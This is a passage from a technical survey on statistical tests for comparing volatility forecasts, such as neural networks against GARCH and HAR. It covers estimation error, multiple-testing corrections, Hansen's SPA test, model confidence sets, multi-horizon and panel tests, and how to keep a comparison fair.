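A simple case with parameters estimated only once shows how this can happen. Suppose the true variance is always 1 and returns are normal. Forecast 1 is always 1.1. Forecast 2 is the average squared return over 200 past days, which has a standard error of 0.1. Averaged over all possible 200-day samples, the squared distance from the true variance is 0.01 for both forecasts, so their expected squared-error losses are equal.

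If the average comes out at 1.05, forecast 2 has the lower expected loss on every test day, by 0.0075. With squared returns as the proxy, the Diebold-Mariano statistic is centred on about 1.7 after 1,000 days, 3.4 after 4,000 and 5.3 after 10,000. Almost any other estimate would also make the statistic diverge, either upward or downward.

The rejection is correct about these two forecasts and wrong only about the average over all the estimation samples that might have occurred. Researchers often train a neural network only once, so the test can show that one fitted network beats GARCH, but not that the training method usually produces a network that does.

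A rolling window updates the estimates as new data arrive. However, *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models* (Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht, 2024) reports a result by Zhu and Timmermann that, with a rolling window, Giacomini and White's null hypothesis is valid only if dependence in the data ends after one window length. A GARCH process does not meet this condition exactly, because the effect of a shock fades but never fully disappears.

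### Two conditions for machine learning

West assumed a fixed number of parameters, with estimation errors that shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{R}$. Machine learning methods often have more parameters than observations, and their errors shrink more slowly. *Extending the Scope of Inference About Predictive Ability to Machine Learning Methods* (Escanciano and Parra, 2024) gives two main conditions under which the ordinary test is still valid for the second hypothesis.

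The first is the zero-mean condition. The slope of the expected test loss must be zero at the parameters that training approaches, which is West's $F = 0$. The second is a fast rate of learning:

$$\sqrt{T}\;E\left[(\hat h_t - h_t^*)^2\right] \to 0$$

where $\hat h_t$ is the fitted model's forecast and $h_t^*$ the forecast it would make with the best parameters. If $T$ and $R$ grow together, the average squared gap must shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{R}$.

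The factor $\sqrt{T}$ appears because a longer test period makes any remaining gap easier to detect. In the worked example with a daily standard deviation of 0.2, if imperfect training adds 0.005 to the network's expected QLIKE, the statistic falls by about 0.8 with 1,000 test days and by about 1.6 with 4,000.

Escanciano and Parra ran simulations with the Lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero. The ordinary confidence intervals worked well when only five predictors mattered, but failed when the number of useful predictors grew with the sample size or when the predictors were nearly copies of each other. A shorter test period helped, and their recommended split of 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing is close to the one Christensen and colleagues use.

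Escanciano and Parra also prove a result for deep networks that predict a yes-or-no outcome. For independent observations, it requires the true function's smoothness index, roughly the number of times the function can be differentiated, to be larger than the number of inputs. The index would have to exceed 3 for HAR's three averages and 100 for 100 past daily volatilities. Dependence between days makes the requirement stricter. These conditions are sufficient, so a network may still learn quickly when they fail, but a researcher cannot assume that it does.

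### Training on squared error and testing on QLIKE

The zero-mean condition can fail when a researcher trains a model on squared error and tests it on QLIKE. With an unbiased proxy, the best parameters under squared error satisfy

$$E\left[(h_t - \sigma_t^2)\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial\theta}\right] = 0$$

and the best parameters under QLIKE satisfy

$$E\left[\frac{h_t - \sigma_t^2}{h_t^2}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial\theta}\right] = 0$$

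If the model can reproduce the true variance, both conditions hold at the same parameters, because $h_t - \sigma_t^2$ is zero every day. Otherwise the factor $1/h_t^2$ gives calm days much more weight in the second condition.

Suppose the variance is 1 on calm days, which make up 90% of the sample, and 25 on turbulent days. The model $h_t = \theta x_t$, with $x_t = 1$ on calm days and 20 on turbulent ones, cannot match both variances with a single $\theta$.

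| Training loss | Best $\theta$ | Calm forecast | Turbulent forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1.245 | 1.245 | 24.9 |
| QLIKE | 1.025 | 1.025 | 20.5 |

A model trained on squared error forecasts turbulent days almost correctly, but its forecasts for calm days are 24% too high. This raises its expected QLIKE by 0.018, more than the 0.015 advantage in the worked example.

It also affects the standard error. At $\theta = 1.245$, expected QLIKE has a slope of

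$$\frac{1}{1.245} - \frac{1.025}{1.245^2} \approx 0.14$$

If the model is estimated once and $\hat\theta$ has a standard error of 0.05, estimation adds a component of $0.14 \times 0.05 = 0.007$ to the uncertainty about the average loss. In the worked example with independent days, this would raise the standard error from 0.0063 to 0.0095 and lower the statistic from 2.37 to 1.58.

This problem comes from restrictions on the function, such as a linear form or too few units. Penalties on the weights and early stopping can have a similar effect. Missing inputs alone do not cause it, because if a network is flexible enough to learn the average variance for every combination of its inputs, that average is the best forecast under both losses.

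Training on QLIKE makes the slope zero, and a short test period reduces the slope's effect. A researcher can also limit the claim to the forecasts that were actually made. This is separate from how much the training loss changes a network's results in practice.

### Tests for overlapping models

Two models overlap if they use different predictors but only the shared ones, or none at all, improve the forecast. For example, one network might add trading volume to a GARCH forecast and another might add news counts, but neither addition helps. Neither network is a special case of the other, but at their best parameters both return the GARCH forecast, so the loss differential is zero every day.

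Corradi and colleagues solve this by adding random noise to the test statistic:

$$\frac{\sqrt{T}\,\bar d + \eta\,\sqrt{T}\,\bar\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\hat V + \eta^2\,\overline{\varepsilon^2}}}$$

The $\varepsilon_t$ are independent, computer-generated standard normal draws, bars denote averages over the test period, and $\eta$ shrinks as the sample grows. The noise hardly matters in a large sample if the forecasts differ from day to day. If the differential is nearly zero, the noise dominates and the statistic is still approximately normal.

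The simulations used linear models and squared error loss, with 100 to 300 days for estimation and 100 to 300 for testing. The table shows how often nominal 5% tests rejected the null hypothesis.

| Case | Ordinary test with HAC standard error | Test with added noise |
|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate, overlapping | 1.4% to 5.4% | 3.9% to 5.5% |
| Equally accurate, not overlapping | 6.4% to 8.9% | 5.8% to 7.3% |
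| One model better, 100 test days | 93% to 95% | 78% to 80% |
| One model better, 300 test days | 100% | 99% to 100% |

The test has better size but loses some power in short samples. Two researchers with the same data can also reach different conclusions because they drew different random numbers. Requiring the test to reject with several independent draws avoids most of these disagreements, but makes it very conservative when the models overlap.

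The theory covers smooth losses that depend on the forecast error, and QLIKE is one of these if the error is measured in logarithms. With $u = \log y - \log h$,

$$\frac{y}{h} - \log\frac{y}{h} - 1 = e^u - u - 1$$

When written in terms of the error in log variance, QLIKE is the Linex loss, one of Corradi and colleagues' examples. For their theory to apply, the model must forecast the logarithm of the variance, and the researcher must either train it on QLIKE or keep the test period very short compared with the estimation period. The theory also requires the derivatives of the loss to have more than eight finite moments, which is a strong assumption for heavy-tailed volatility data.

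### A test that does not need to know how the forecasts were made

West's correction requires knowing the model, the estimation method and the sample sizes, which outsiders rarely do. Demetrescu and colleagues avoid the correction by using the short moving windows described earlier, in which chance variation in the losses is much larger than the effect of estimation error. Their test compares the largest absolute window average with critical values for a maximum. It resembles the fluctuation test, but each window's share of the test period shrinks toward zero as the period grows. Their rule gives a 26-day window for a 1,000-day test period.

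They simulated two cases in which the training method does not match the squared-error test loss. In the first, the forecasters use instrumental variables, a method for estimating causal effects that does not minimise squared error. In the second, one forecaster uses the Lasso and the other uses ridge regression, which shrinks all coefficients towards zero. The forecasts should be equally accurate in both cases, so a 5% test should reject 5% of the time.

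| Estimation days | Test days | Instrumental variables: Diebold-Mariano | Instrumental variables: moving windows | Lasso and ridge: Diebold-Mariano | Lasso and ridge: moving windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 300 | 45.2% | 18.9% | 27.6% | 15.9% |
| 200 | 200 | 37.3% | 8.8% | 18.2% | 6.7% |
| 500 | 100 | 18.5% | 5.8% | 11.0% | 3.4% |
| 500 | 50 | 14.8% | 4.2% | 9.8% | 1.2% |

The ordinary test did worst when the test period was long compared with the estimation period, as West's theory predicts. The new test's rejection rate was much closer to 5%, though it was still too high when the estimation period was only 50 days.

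Its null hypothesis is that the expected differential is zero on every day, so the test can reject because of a brief advantage that later reverses. When the forecasters had 300 days for estimation and one forecast was better only in the last tenth of a 400-day test period, the new test detected the difference 24.5% of the time and the Diebold-Mariano test 12.8%. The Diebold-Mariano test had more power when one forecast was better throughout. The theory covers powers of the forecast error, such as absolute and squared error, and allows different weights for positive and negative errors, but it does not cover QLIKE.

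## How should many models and several horizons be tested together?

A p-value of 0.03 is much weaker evidence when it is the smallest of many. Ten models give $10 \times 9/2 = 45$ pairs, and comparing each pair at three horizons under two losses takes 270 tests. If every null hypothesis were true and every test had a size of 5%, an average of 13.5 tests would reject falsely.

The simplest remedy is to run fewer tests. A researcher who decides in advance to use GARCH as the benchmark, QLIKE as the loss and one day as the horizon needs only nine tests to compare GARCH with the other nine models.

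### Why the tests are dependent

The 45 pairs come from only ten series of losses. If one network has a lucky test period, it will tend to look better than all nine competitors. Tests at different horizons cover the same market crashes, and tests with different losses use the same forecasts.

Dependence between the tests does not change the average of 13.5 false rejections, but it makes them occur in groups. Suppose ten models are equally good and their losses are independent with the same variance. The 45 pairwise tests produce at least one false rejection 63% of the time, compared with 90% for 45 independent tests. Both cases average 2.25 false rejections, so when any occur, there are about 3.6 on average among the pairwise tests and 2.5 among the independent ones. Several significant results in favour of the same model are therefore weaker evidence than their number suggests.

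### Family-wise error and false discoveries

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false rejection in a family of tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false rejections among all rejections, with the share counted as zero when nothing is rejected. Controlling the family-wise rate is stricter and suits a researcher who will choose a single model to use. Controlling the false discovery rate suits someone who is screening hundreds of stocks and can tolerate a few false rejections.

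The Bonferroni correction controls the family-wise rate by dividing 5% by the number of tests. Sture Holm's 1979 method also controls this rate, with more power. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest of $n$ with $0.05/n$, the next with $0.05/(n-1)$, and so on, and rejects hypotheses until a p-value exceeds its limit. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg's 1995 method controls the false discovery rate. It compares the $i$-th smallest p-value with $0.05\,i/n$, finds the largest p-value within its limit, and rejects the corresponding hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values.

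Here are both methods with five invented p-values:

| p-value | Holm limit | Holm rejects? | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Benjamini-Hochberg rejects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0100 | Yes | 0.01 | Yes |
| 0.012 | 0.0125 | Yes | 0.02 | Yes |
| 0.031 | 0.0167 | No | 0.03 | Yes |
| 0.038 | 0.0250 | No | 0.04 | Yes |
| 0.300 | 0.0500 | No | 0.05 | No |

Benjamini-Hochberg rejects the third hypothesis, even though its p-value of 0.031 is above the limit for that rank, because the fourth p-value is within its limit. Bonferroni would reject only the first hypothesis.

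Holm's method works under any dependence between the tests. The standard guarantee for Benjamini-Hochberg requires independence or a certain kind of positive dependence. Pairwise comparisons may not meet this condition, because a lucky period for model B strengthens the evidence that B beats A but weakens the evidence that C beats B. A stricter version divides the limits by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n$, which is 2.28 for five tests, and works under any dependence. In the example, it would reject only the first hypothesis.

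These corrections need p-values that are accurate far into the tails. With 270 tests, Holm's first limit is 0.000185, which requires a Diebold-Mariano statistic beyond ±3.74. The normal approximation is least reliable there, especially when a few extreme days dominate the losses.

### White's Reality Check

Many studies only test whether any new model beats an established benchmark. The best of many models can look good by luck alone, which White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, compares to a newsletter scam. A swindler tells half the recipients that the market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall, then repeats this each week with only those who received the correct prediction. After ten weeks, ten of the original 10,240 recipients will have received only correct predictions.

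If 20 competitors are exactly as good as GARCH and their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear significantly better in a one-sided 5% test. The Reality Check accounts for this by comparing the best competitor's gain with the largest gain that 20 models exactly as good as GARCH would show by chance.

Let $d_{k,t}$ be the benchmark's loss minus the loss of competitor $k$ on day $t$. The null hypothesis is that no competitor has a lower expected loss than the benchmark:

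$$\max_k E(d_{k,t}) \leq 0$$

The bootstrap version of the test works as follows:

1. Compute each competitor's average gain $\bar d_k$ over the $T$ test days, and record $V = \sqrt{T}\,\max_k \bar d_k$.
2. Build an artificial test period. Start on a random day, then repeatedly take the next day in the data, except that with a small probability, such as 0.1, jump to a new random day. This produces blocks of ten days on average, which preserve short-run dependence.
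3. Use the same days for every competitor, so that the correlations between models survive too.
4. Compute the average gains $\bar d_k^*$ in the artificial period and record $\sqrt{T}\,\max_k(\bar d_k^* - \bar d_k)$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times. The p-value is the share of these artificial maxima that exceed $V$.

Subtracting $\bar d_k$ in step 4 makes every competitor exactly as good as the benchmark in the artificial data. A lucky winner is more likely in this case than in any other the null hypothesis allows.

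White shows that the researcher can skip refitting the models to the artificial data in much the same cases where West's theory allows the ordinary standard error. The list of competitors should include every model the researcher tried, and every training run of a network if the paper reports only the best one. Allowing for other researchers' searches through the same data would also require their models' losses, which are rarely available.

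### Hansen's test for superior predictive ability

Hansen (2003), in *Asymptotic Tests of Composite Hypotheses*, points out that poor competitors can keep the Reality Check from detecting a good one. In the worked example with 1,000 independent days, the network's average gain over GARCH is 0.015, with a standard error of 0.0063 and a one-sided p-value of 0.009. Suppose the test also includes a badly designed competitor whose average gain is −0.20. Its daily differentials have a standard deviation of 1, so its standard error is 0.032.

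Nobody would choose the second competitor, but the Reality Check resets its expected gain to zero and keeps its large standard error. As a result, the second competitor often gains more than 0.015 by chance in the artificial data. If the two competitors' results are independent, the p-value rises from 0.009 to 0.32.

Hansen divides each gain by its standard error, so that erratic models no longer dominate the maximum. He also stops resetting the gains of clearly poor models to zero. In the version of the test published in 2005, a model is clearly poor if its t-statistic is below $-\sqrt{2\log\log T}$, which is −1.97 for 1,000 days. The bad competitor's t-statistic is −6.3, so its artificial gains stay far below zero and don't affect the maximum.

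| Test | p-value with one bad competitor | p-value with 19 bad competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Check | 0.32 | above 0.99 |
| Standardised gains only | 0.018 | 0.16 |
| Hansen's test, with both changes | 0.009 | 0.009 |

Hansen advises against using the Reality Check in its original form. He and Lunde later applied his own test to 330 volatility models.

A rejection shows only that at least one competitor beats the benchmark. Bauer describes a stepwise extension by Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf that identifies which competitors do. It sets aside those whose statistics exceed the critical value, computes a lower critical value for the rest, and repeats until no remaining statistic exceeds the critical value.

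A high p-value does not show that the benchmark is best, because a short or noisy test period can also produce one. *Data driven value-at-risk forecasting using a SVR-GARCH-KDE hybrid* (2020) runs Hansen's test with each model in turn as the benchmark, and interprets a high p-value as a sign that none of the alternatives is superior. However, it treats its p-values as only indicative because it runs so many tests.

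Finding a suitable critical value is one of the main difficulties of these tests, according to *On the Size Control of the Hybrid Test for Predictive Ability* (2020). Even if a test's size provably approaches 5% for each fixed set of expected gains, at any given sample size the test may still reject too often for some set. The paper shows that its own modified test lacks the stronger guarantee that would cover all such sets at once. Heavy tails are a separate problem, since White's theory relies on a normal limit for the average gains. Frederiksen and colleagues extend their theory for heavy-tailed differentials to this hypothesis.

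### The model confidence set

Sometimes there is no natural benchmark. Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, start with all the models and eliminate the worst one at a time:

1. Test whether all the remaining models have the same expected loss.
2. If the test rejects, remove the model that does worst relative to its standard error and return to step 1.
3. If the test does not reject, stop. The remaining models form the model confidence set.

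The statistic in step 1 is usually either the largest Diebold-Mariano statistic among all remaining pairs or the largest statistic from comparing each remaining model with the average of all remaining models. A bootstrap like White's supplies the critical value. The pairwise statistic tends to give smaller sets that still have the right coverage.

Many papers report a p-value for each model. It is the largest p-value from step 1 up to the point where the procedure removes that model, and the last model gets a value of 1 by convention. In this invented example, the procedure starts with six models:

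| Order of removal | Model | p-value in step 1 | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60-day average | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 2 | GARCH | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 3 | Network A | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| 4 | Asymmetric GARCH | 0.140 | 0.140 |
| 5 | Network B | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| Last | HAR | – | 1.000 |

The 95% set contains asymmetric GARCH, network B and HAR, because their reported p-values are above 0.05. The 80% set contains only network B and HAR. Network A's reported p-value is 0.030, not 0.020, because the procedure can only reach network A after removing GARCH.

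As with an ordinary confidence interval, the confidence level describes how often the procedure works over repeated test periods. If several models are tied for best, a 95% set contains all of them in at least 95% of long test periods. Bauer explains that if one model is best, the probability that the set contains it approaches 1 as the test period grows.

### What a large set means

Hansen and colleagues attribute large sets to uninformative data, so finding nine of ten models in the set does not show that the nine forecast equally well. The first step of the procedure must account for every pairwise comparison, so it needs stronger evidence than a single test. For ten equally good models with independent losses of equal variance, the largest of the 45 pairwise statistics exceeds 3.16 in 5% of samples.

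In the worked example with autocorrelated days, a single test on 1,000 days would detect a true advantage of 0.015 about 41% of the time. If the statistic for the same pair had to be beyond 3.16, the test would detect it only about 8% of the time. A set with nine models may therefore contain some that are 5% worse than the best, and a longer test period or a less noisy proxy might eliminate them.

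In *Multi-Horizon Forecast Comparison*, Quaedvlieg (2019) simulated a version of the procedure with ten models, test periods of 250 to 1,000 observations and a confidence level of 80%. When all ten models were equally good, the procedure kept all of them in about 80% of samples, as it should. When one model was best, the set almost always contained it. Fewer inferior models remained in the set when the test period was longer or the differences between models were larger.

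Like the Diebold-Mariano test, the procedure is weak when applied to tail-risk forecasts. In Bauer's simulations, it had little power to eliminate models that underestimated risk at the 1% and 2.5% levels. Reliable conclusions require test periods of several years, and by then the ranking of the models may have changed.

### Why the best horizon misleads

A researcher who tests forecasts for the next day, week and month at the 5% level has three chances of a false positive. If the tests were independent, at least one would reject a true null hypothesis 14% of the time. Correlation between the horizons lowers that figure, but it stays above 5%.

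The result can also change sharply between neighbouring horizons. Quaedvlieg compared two ways of forecasting 170 monthly American economic series from 2 to 24 months ahead. Iterated forecasts apply a one-month model repeatedly, while direct forecasts fit a separate regression for each horizon. With four lags in the models, the Diebold-Mariano test favoured iterated forecasts for almost 50% of the series at 19 months and for about 30% at 20 months. There is no economic reason to expect such a difference, so reporting only one of these horizons would be misleading.

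Quaedvlieg proposes two ways to test all the horizons together. Let $\mu_h$ be the expected loss differential at horizon $h$, with positive values favouring the network over GARCH. The network has average superior predictive ability if

$$\sum_h w_h\,\mu_h > 0$$

for weights $w_h$ that add up to 1. It has uniform superior predictive ability if it is better at every horizon:

$$\min_h \mu_h > 0$$

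### The average test

The average test applies the Diebold-Mariano test to a weighted average of the loss differentials across horizons. The researcher computes this average for each forecast date and tests the mean of the resulting series, using a standard error that allows for the overlap between long-horizon forecasts. If the network's expected gains are 0.015 at one day, 0.010 at five days and −0.004 at 22 days, the equally weighted average is 0.007, so the network is better on average even though it is worse at 22 days.

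If losses are averaged across horizons, the weights should reflect how the forecasts will be used, and the researcher should fix them beforehand. With squared error, forecasts of total variance over 22 days produce much larger losses than one-day forecasts and can dominate an equally weighted average. QLIKE avoids this difference in scale.

Combining horizons can increase power, since a small but consistent advantage may be significant only when the horizons are pooled. In the application to economic series, the average test favoured iterated forecasts for 50% to 70% of the series, more than the single-horizon tests did. But adding a horizon where the losses are very noisy and the gain is small can reduce power. Like Giacomini and White's theory, Quaedvlieg's excludes expanding estimation windows.

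### A correction to the uniform test

The uniform test uses the smallest of the Diebold-Mariano statistics across all horizons. Quaedvlieg finds its critical value with a bootstrap in which the two forecasts are equally good at every horizon. The smallest of several statistics tends to be low, so this critical value is below 1.645 and can be negative. A forecast can therefore be judged better at every horizon even if it did worse at one of them in the sample.

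*Multi-horizon uniform superior predictive ability revisited* (Monschang, Trede and Wilfling, 2023) shows that this critical value is too low. The null hypothesis is that the network fails to beat GARCH at one or more horizons. This includes the case where the two are equal at one horizon and the network is far better at all the others. The smallest statistic then almost always comes from the horizon where they are equal, so it is approximately standard normal.

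With three independent horizons, the bootstrapped critical value would be about 0.34, because all three statistics exceed that value 5% of the time when the forecasts are equal everywhere. But a single standard normal statistic exceeds 0.34 about 37% of the time. If the network is clearly better at two horizons and only equal at the third, the test would therefore falsely indicate that it is better at all three in about 37% of samples. With 20 independent horizons and equality at only one, the error rate would be 86%. Correlation between horizons reduces the problem but does not remove it. In simulations by Monschang and colleagues with correlated horizons, the error rate still rose steeply with the number of horizons.

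Quaedvlieg checked the test's size using forecasts that were equal at every horizon, the only case in which the bootstrapped value is right. Another of his simulations showed a sign of the problem, as a nominal 5% test found one model uniformly better in up to 20% of samples even though it was worse at the shortest horizon and better only at the others.

The corrected test requires the smallest statistic to exceed 1.645, so the network must be significantly better at every horizon in a one-sided test. It needs no further adjustment for the number of horizons, because a false claim requires a false rejection at every horizon where the network is not better. Suppose the statistics are 2.4 at one day, 1.8 at five days and 0.5 at 22 days. The smallest exceeds the bootstrapped value of 0.34 but not 1.645, so the corrected test would not support the claim of uniform superiority that the bootstrapped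 value would.

Monschang and colleagues repeated the test on four of Quaedvlieg's economic series. He had found iterated forecasts uniformly better for two of them, whatever the longest horizon. With the corrected critical value, that result was significant only when the comparison covered a single horizon of two months. His finding in favour of direct forecasts for a third series disappeared. The correction appeared in the *Journal of Business and Economic Statistics* in January 2026, so uniform tests in earlier volatility studies are worth checking.

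Software can still produce the old result. The R package forecastdom uses bootstrapped critical values for its version of the uniform test. According to its documentation, the null hypothesis is that the benchmark is at least as good as the competitor at every horizon. Rejecting it would show only that the competitor is better at at least one horizon. Users can avoid the problem by computing the Diebold-Mariano statistic for each horizon and comparing the smallest with 1.645.

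The corrected test is strict and will often find no winner. As a compromise that needs no weights, Monschang and colleagues suggest sorting each method's expected losses from smallest to largest and comparing the running totals. Suppose the network's losses at three horizons are 0.20, 0.15 and 0.17, and GARCH's are 0.22, 0.18 and 0.16. The running totals are 0.15, 0.32 and 0.52 for the network and 0.16, 0.34 and 0.56 for GARCH. The network wins under this definition because each of its totals is lower, even though its loss is higher at the third horizon. Monschang and colleagues leave a formal test to later work.

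### Many stocks

Volatility studies often repeat a comparison for many stocks and count how many tests reject equal accuracy. This count overstates the evidence because stocks become volatile at the same time. If a network happens to forecast volatility well during one market crash, it will probably look better for most stocks.

Suppose a network and GARCH are equally good for each of 29 stocks, the number in Christensen and colleagues' study. On average, 1.45 of the 29 tests will reject at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, six or more will reject in only 0.3% of samples. If each pair of test statistics has a correlation of 0.5, that figure rises to about 7%, so six rejections would be unremarkable.

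A simple panel test avoids the problem by averaging across stocks before testing. For each day, the researcher computes

$$\bar d_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_{i,t}$$

where $d_{i,t}$ is the loss differential for stock $i$ and $N$ is the number of stocks, and then runs a Diebold-Mariano test on this single daily series. If the differentials move together, their average varies more from day to day, and the standard error reflects this without any need to estimate the correlations.

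Suppose the expected differential for each stock is 0.015, with a daily standard deviation of 0.2, a correlation of 0.5 between stocks and no correlation between days. Over 1,000 days:

| Method | Standard error | Expected statistic |
|---|---|---|
| One stock | 0.0063 | 2.4 |
| 29 stocks, averaged each day | 0.0045 | 3.3 |
| 29,000 stock-days, treated as independent | 0.0012 | 12.8 |

The 29 stocks provide only about as much information as two independent ones. Adding more stocks with the same correlation would hardly help, but a longer test period would.

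Testing the daily average shows whether the network is better for the group as a whole, so gains on some stocks can offset losses on others. The most volatile stocks also dominate the average under squared error, but not under QLIKE. Other panel tests use the stricter null hypothesis that the expected differential is zero for each stock, or for each sector. To find out which stocks benefit, a researcher can apply the Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg correction to the individual p-values, or use a bootstrap that resamples the same days for all stocks.

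### Conditional tests with several competitors

Testing several models together can also show when each one does well. *Statistical tests for equal predictive ability across multiple forecasting methods* (Borup and Thyrsgaard, 2017) extends Giacomini and White's conditional test to any number of methods.

For ten methods, the test uses the nine loss differentials between neighbours in a list. With two conditioning variables, such as a constant and an indicator for a turbulent day, that gives 18 products, which all have mean zero under the null hypothesis. For one-day forecasts, the test statistic is

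$$S = T\,\bar m'\,\hat\Sigma^{-1}\,\bar m$$

where $\bar m$ contains the 18 averages and $\hat\Sigma$ estimates the covariance matrix of the products. If the null hypothesis is true, $S$ has approximately a chi-squared distribution with 18 degrees of freedom, so a 5% test rejects above 28.9. The order of the methods in the list does not affect $S$, and the single joint test needs no correction for multiple comparisons.

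The matrix has 171 different variances and covariances, a lot to estimate from 250 days. In simulations, the basic conditional test rejected a true null hypothesis somewhat too often when there were many products. Setting small covariances to zero largely solved this. A second adjustment, which adds to the statistic when a few averages are very large, increased power when only one method differed from the rest.

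A rejection doesn't identify the best method, so Borup and Thyrsgaard add an elimination procedure like the model confidence set. Their procedure uses recent data to predict each method's relative loss from current conditions, then sorts the methods into groups whose members the test cannot distinguish. The best group can therefore change from day to day.

They applied the procedure to variance forecasts for the S&P 500 from 2009 to 2013. HAR models did better than ARCH and GARCH models that used only daily returns. Adding realized variance to GARCH made it comparable to the best HAR models. In normal markets, the original HAR model was consistently in the best group until the "Flash Crash" of May 6, 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. It dropped out of the group completely afterwards. Several newer versions of HAR were indistinguishable on average but did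 better in different conditions. Combining forecasts according to those conditions gave significantly better results than any individual method.

When one model is the benchmark, a corresponding test, published by Jia Li, Zhipeng Liao and Rogier Quaedvlieg in 2022, checks whether any competitor beats it under any conditions. The null hypothesis is that the benchmark's expected loss is no higher than any competitor's at every value of a chosen variable, such as yesterday's volatility. The test estimates each competitor's expected gain over the benchmark as a flexible curve over that variable, and rejects the null if the highest point on any of the curves is further above zero than chance would explain. A GARCH model that is best on average can therefore be rejected if a network clearly beats it in turbulent markets. Running the test with each model in turn as the benchmark gives a confidence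 set for a model that is best under all conditions, and the set can be empty if no such model exists.

Conditional tests remain valid when an unbiased proxy replaces the true variance, as *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error* (2021) shows for forecasts of a conditional mean. But if realized variance is too low on turbulent days, a model may appear better on those days only because its forecasts are lower. Splitting the test period by market conditions also leaves fewer days for each comparison, which makes the extra power from realized variance especially valuable.

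## What makes a test of a neural network against GARCH unfair?

A Diebold-Mariano test can be statistically valid and still be unfair. A model's forecast losses depend partly on the data it used, the quantity it learned to forecast, the training loss and the refitting schedule. If any of these differ between the network and GARCH, a significant result may have little to do with the network's design.

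### Different data

A standard GARCH model uses only daily returns. Networks often receive realized variance, which measures recent volatility far more precisely, so the comparison favours the network.

Lee and Kayaki (2026), in *Long-memory GARCH via a two-dimensional Markov chain*, show how much a model's input data can matter. They scored one-day forecasts from several models against realized variance, using the last 30% of the data for five stock indices and Bitcoin. GARCH(1,1) and two long-memory versions, in which shocks fade more slowly, used only returns, while HAR used past realized variance. The table shows average QLIKE.

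| Market | GARCH(1,1) | New long-memory GARCH | FIGARCH (older long-memory version) | HAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 0.3766 | 0.3725 | 0.3659 | 0.2448 |
| FTSE 100 | 0.2809 | 0.2809 | 0.2726 | 0.2532 |
| DAX | 0.2210 | 0.2205 | 0.2189 | 0.1751 |
| Nikkei 225 | 0.3689 | 0.3737 | 0.3624 | 0.2925 |
| KOSPI | 0.2131 | 0.2081 | 0.1731 | 0.1408 |
| Bitcoin | 0.3358 | 0.3361 | 0.3121 | 0.2804 |

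HAR had the lowest loss in all six markets, 10% to 35% below GARCH(1,1), and its advantage over the new long-memory model was significant in every market. FIGARCH, which makes more elaborate use of returns, improved on GARCH(1,1) by 3% or less in four markets. HAR is only a linear regression with four coefficients, so a network that beats GARCH by 20% may have learned nothing beyond what HAR can capture.

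HAR is therefore the minimum benchmark for a network that uses realized variance. Realized GARCH is another benchmark, suited to networks that extend the GARCH equations. *Deep Learning Enhanced Realized GARCH* (2023) compares its network-based model with both GARCH and realized GARCH on 31 stock indices. Only the comparison with realized GARCH separates the effect of the network from that of the better data.

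If the network uses the sign of past returns, the benchmark should too. The GJR model, an asymmetric GARCH, does so with one extra parameter. In Lee and Kayaki's data, it raised the in-sample log-likelihood by 9 to 102 points for the stock indices, whereas SIC would require only about 4 to justify the parameter. But on 21 funds and shares, *Estimation History and Retransformation in Machine-Learning Range-Variance Forecasting* found that GJR lowered out-of-sample QLIKE by less than 0.005, which was not significant after a Holm correction.

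Extra predictors cause the same problem in comparisons with HAR. The same paper tested XGBoost, which sums many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. With 18 predictors, XGBoost had a QLIKE 0.003 lower than HAR with three. But a linear regression with the same 18 predictors had a QLIKE 0.016 lower than HAR, so XGBoost's advantage came from the extra predictors rather than the trees. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving a linear model every input the network receives.

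A test can also favour GARCH by giving the network too little data. With $\beta = 0.90$, a GARCH forecast puts only 41% of its weight on squared returns from the last five days, so a network given just those five days lacks most of the information in the GARCH forecast. The network would need 29 days to cover 95% of the weight. Adding the GARCH forecast as an input also works, but makes the models nested.

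### Different hours

A GARCH model fitted to close-to-close returns is at a disadvantage when its forecasts are scored against realized variance that excludes overnight returns. If 20% of close-to-close variance arises overnight, a perfect GARCH forecast is $1/0.8 = 1.25$ times the expected realized variance.

By the formula in *Nonparametric GARCH* (2026), this raises GARCH's expected QLIKE by

$$0.8 - \log 0.8 - 1 = 0.023$$

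A network trained on realized variance does not have this extra loss. If the researcher scores both models against squared close-to-close returns instead, the network's forecasts are 20% too low, which gives GARCH an advantage of 0.027 in QLIKE loss.

Lee and Kayaki avoid the mismatch for the stock indices by fitting GARCH to open-to-close returns. *More Mentions, Less Information?* (2026) instead adds the squared overnight return to the squared returns of 26 fifteen-minute intervals, which covers the whole day but makes the proxy noisier. Under the same simple assumptions as before, adding the squared overnight return to 78 squared intraday returns raises the proxy's typical error from 16% to 31% of the true variance if 20% of that variance occurs overnight.

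Another option is to multiply realized variance by a constant so that its average matches the average squared daily return. *Deep Learning Enhanced Realized GARCH* does this with Hansen and Lunde's (2005) method. Scaling by a constant adds no overnight noise, but it treats the overnight share of the variance as fixed.

*Overnight GARCH-Itô Volatility Models* (2021) instead multiplies the forecast by 1 plus the average ratio of the squared overnight return to realized variance. This can raise the forecast too much. Suppose the overnight variance is always 0.25, and the variance in trading hours is 0.5 on half the days and 1.5 on the rest. The average ratio is 0.33, so the method raises the forecast by 33%, although the overnight variance is only 25% of the average variance in trading hours. With any method, the researcher should estimate the scaling factor on training data.

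### Different training losses

Fitting GARCH with the usual likelihood minimises QLIKE. If the network is trained on squared error, scoring with QLIKE therefore favours GARCH, and scoring with squared error favours the network.

A network can minimise QLIKE directly. If its output $f$ is the logarithm of the variance forecast and $y$ is the proxy, the training loss is

$$y\,e^{-f} + f$$

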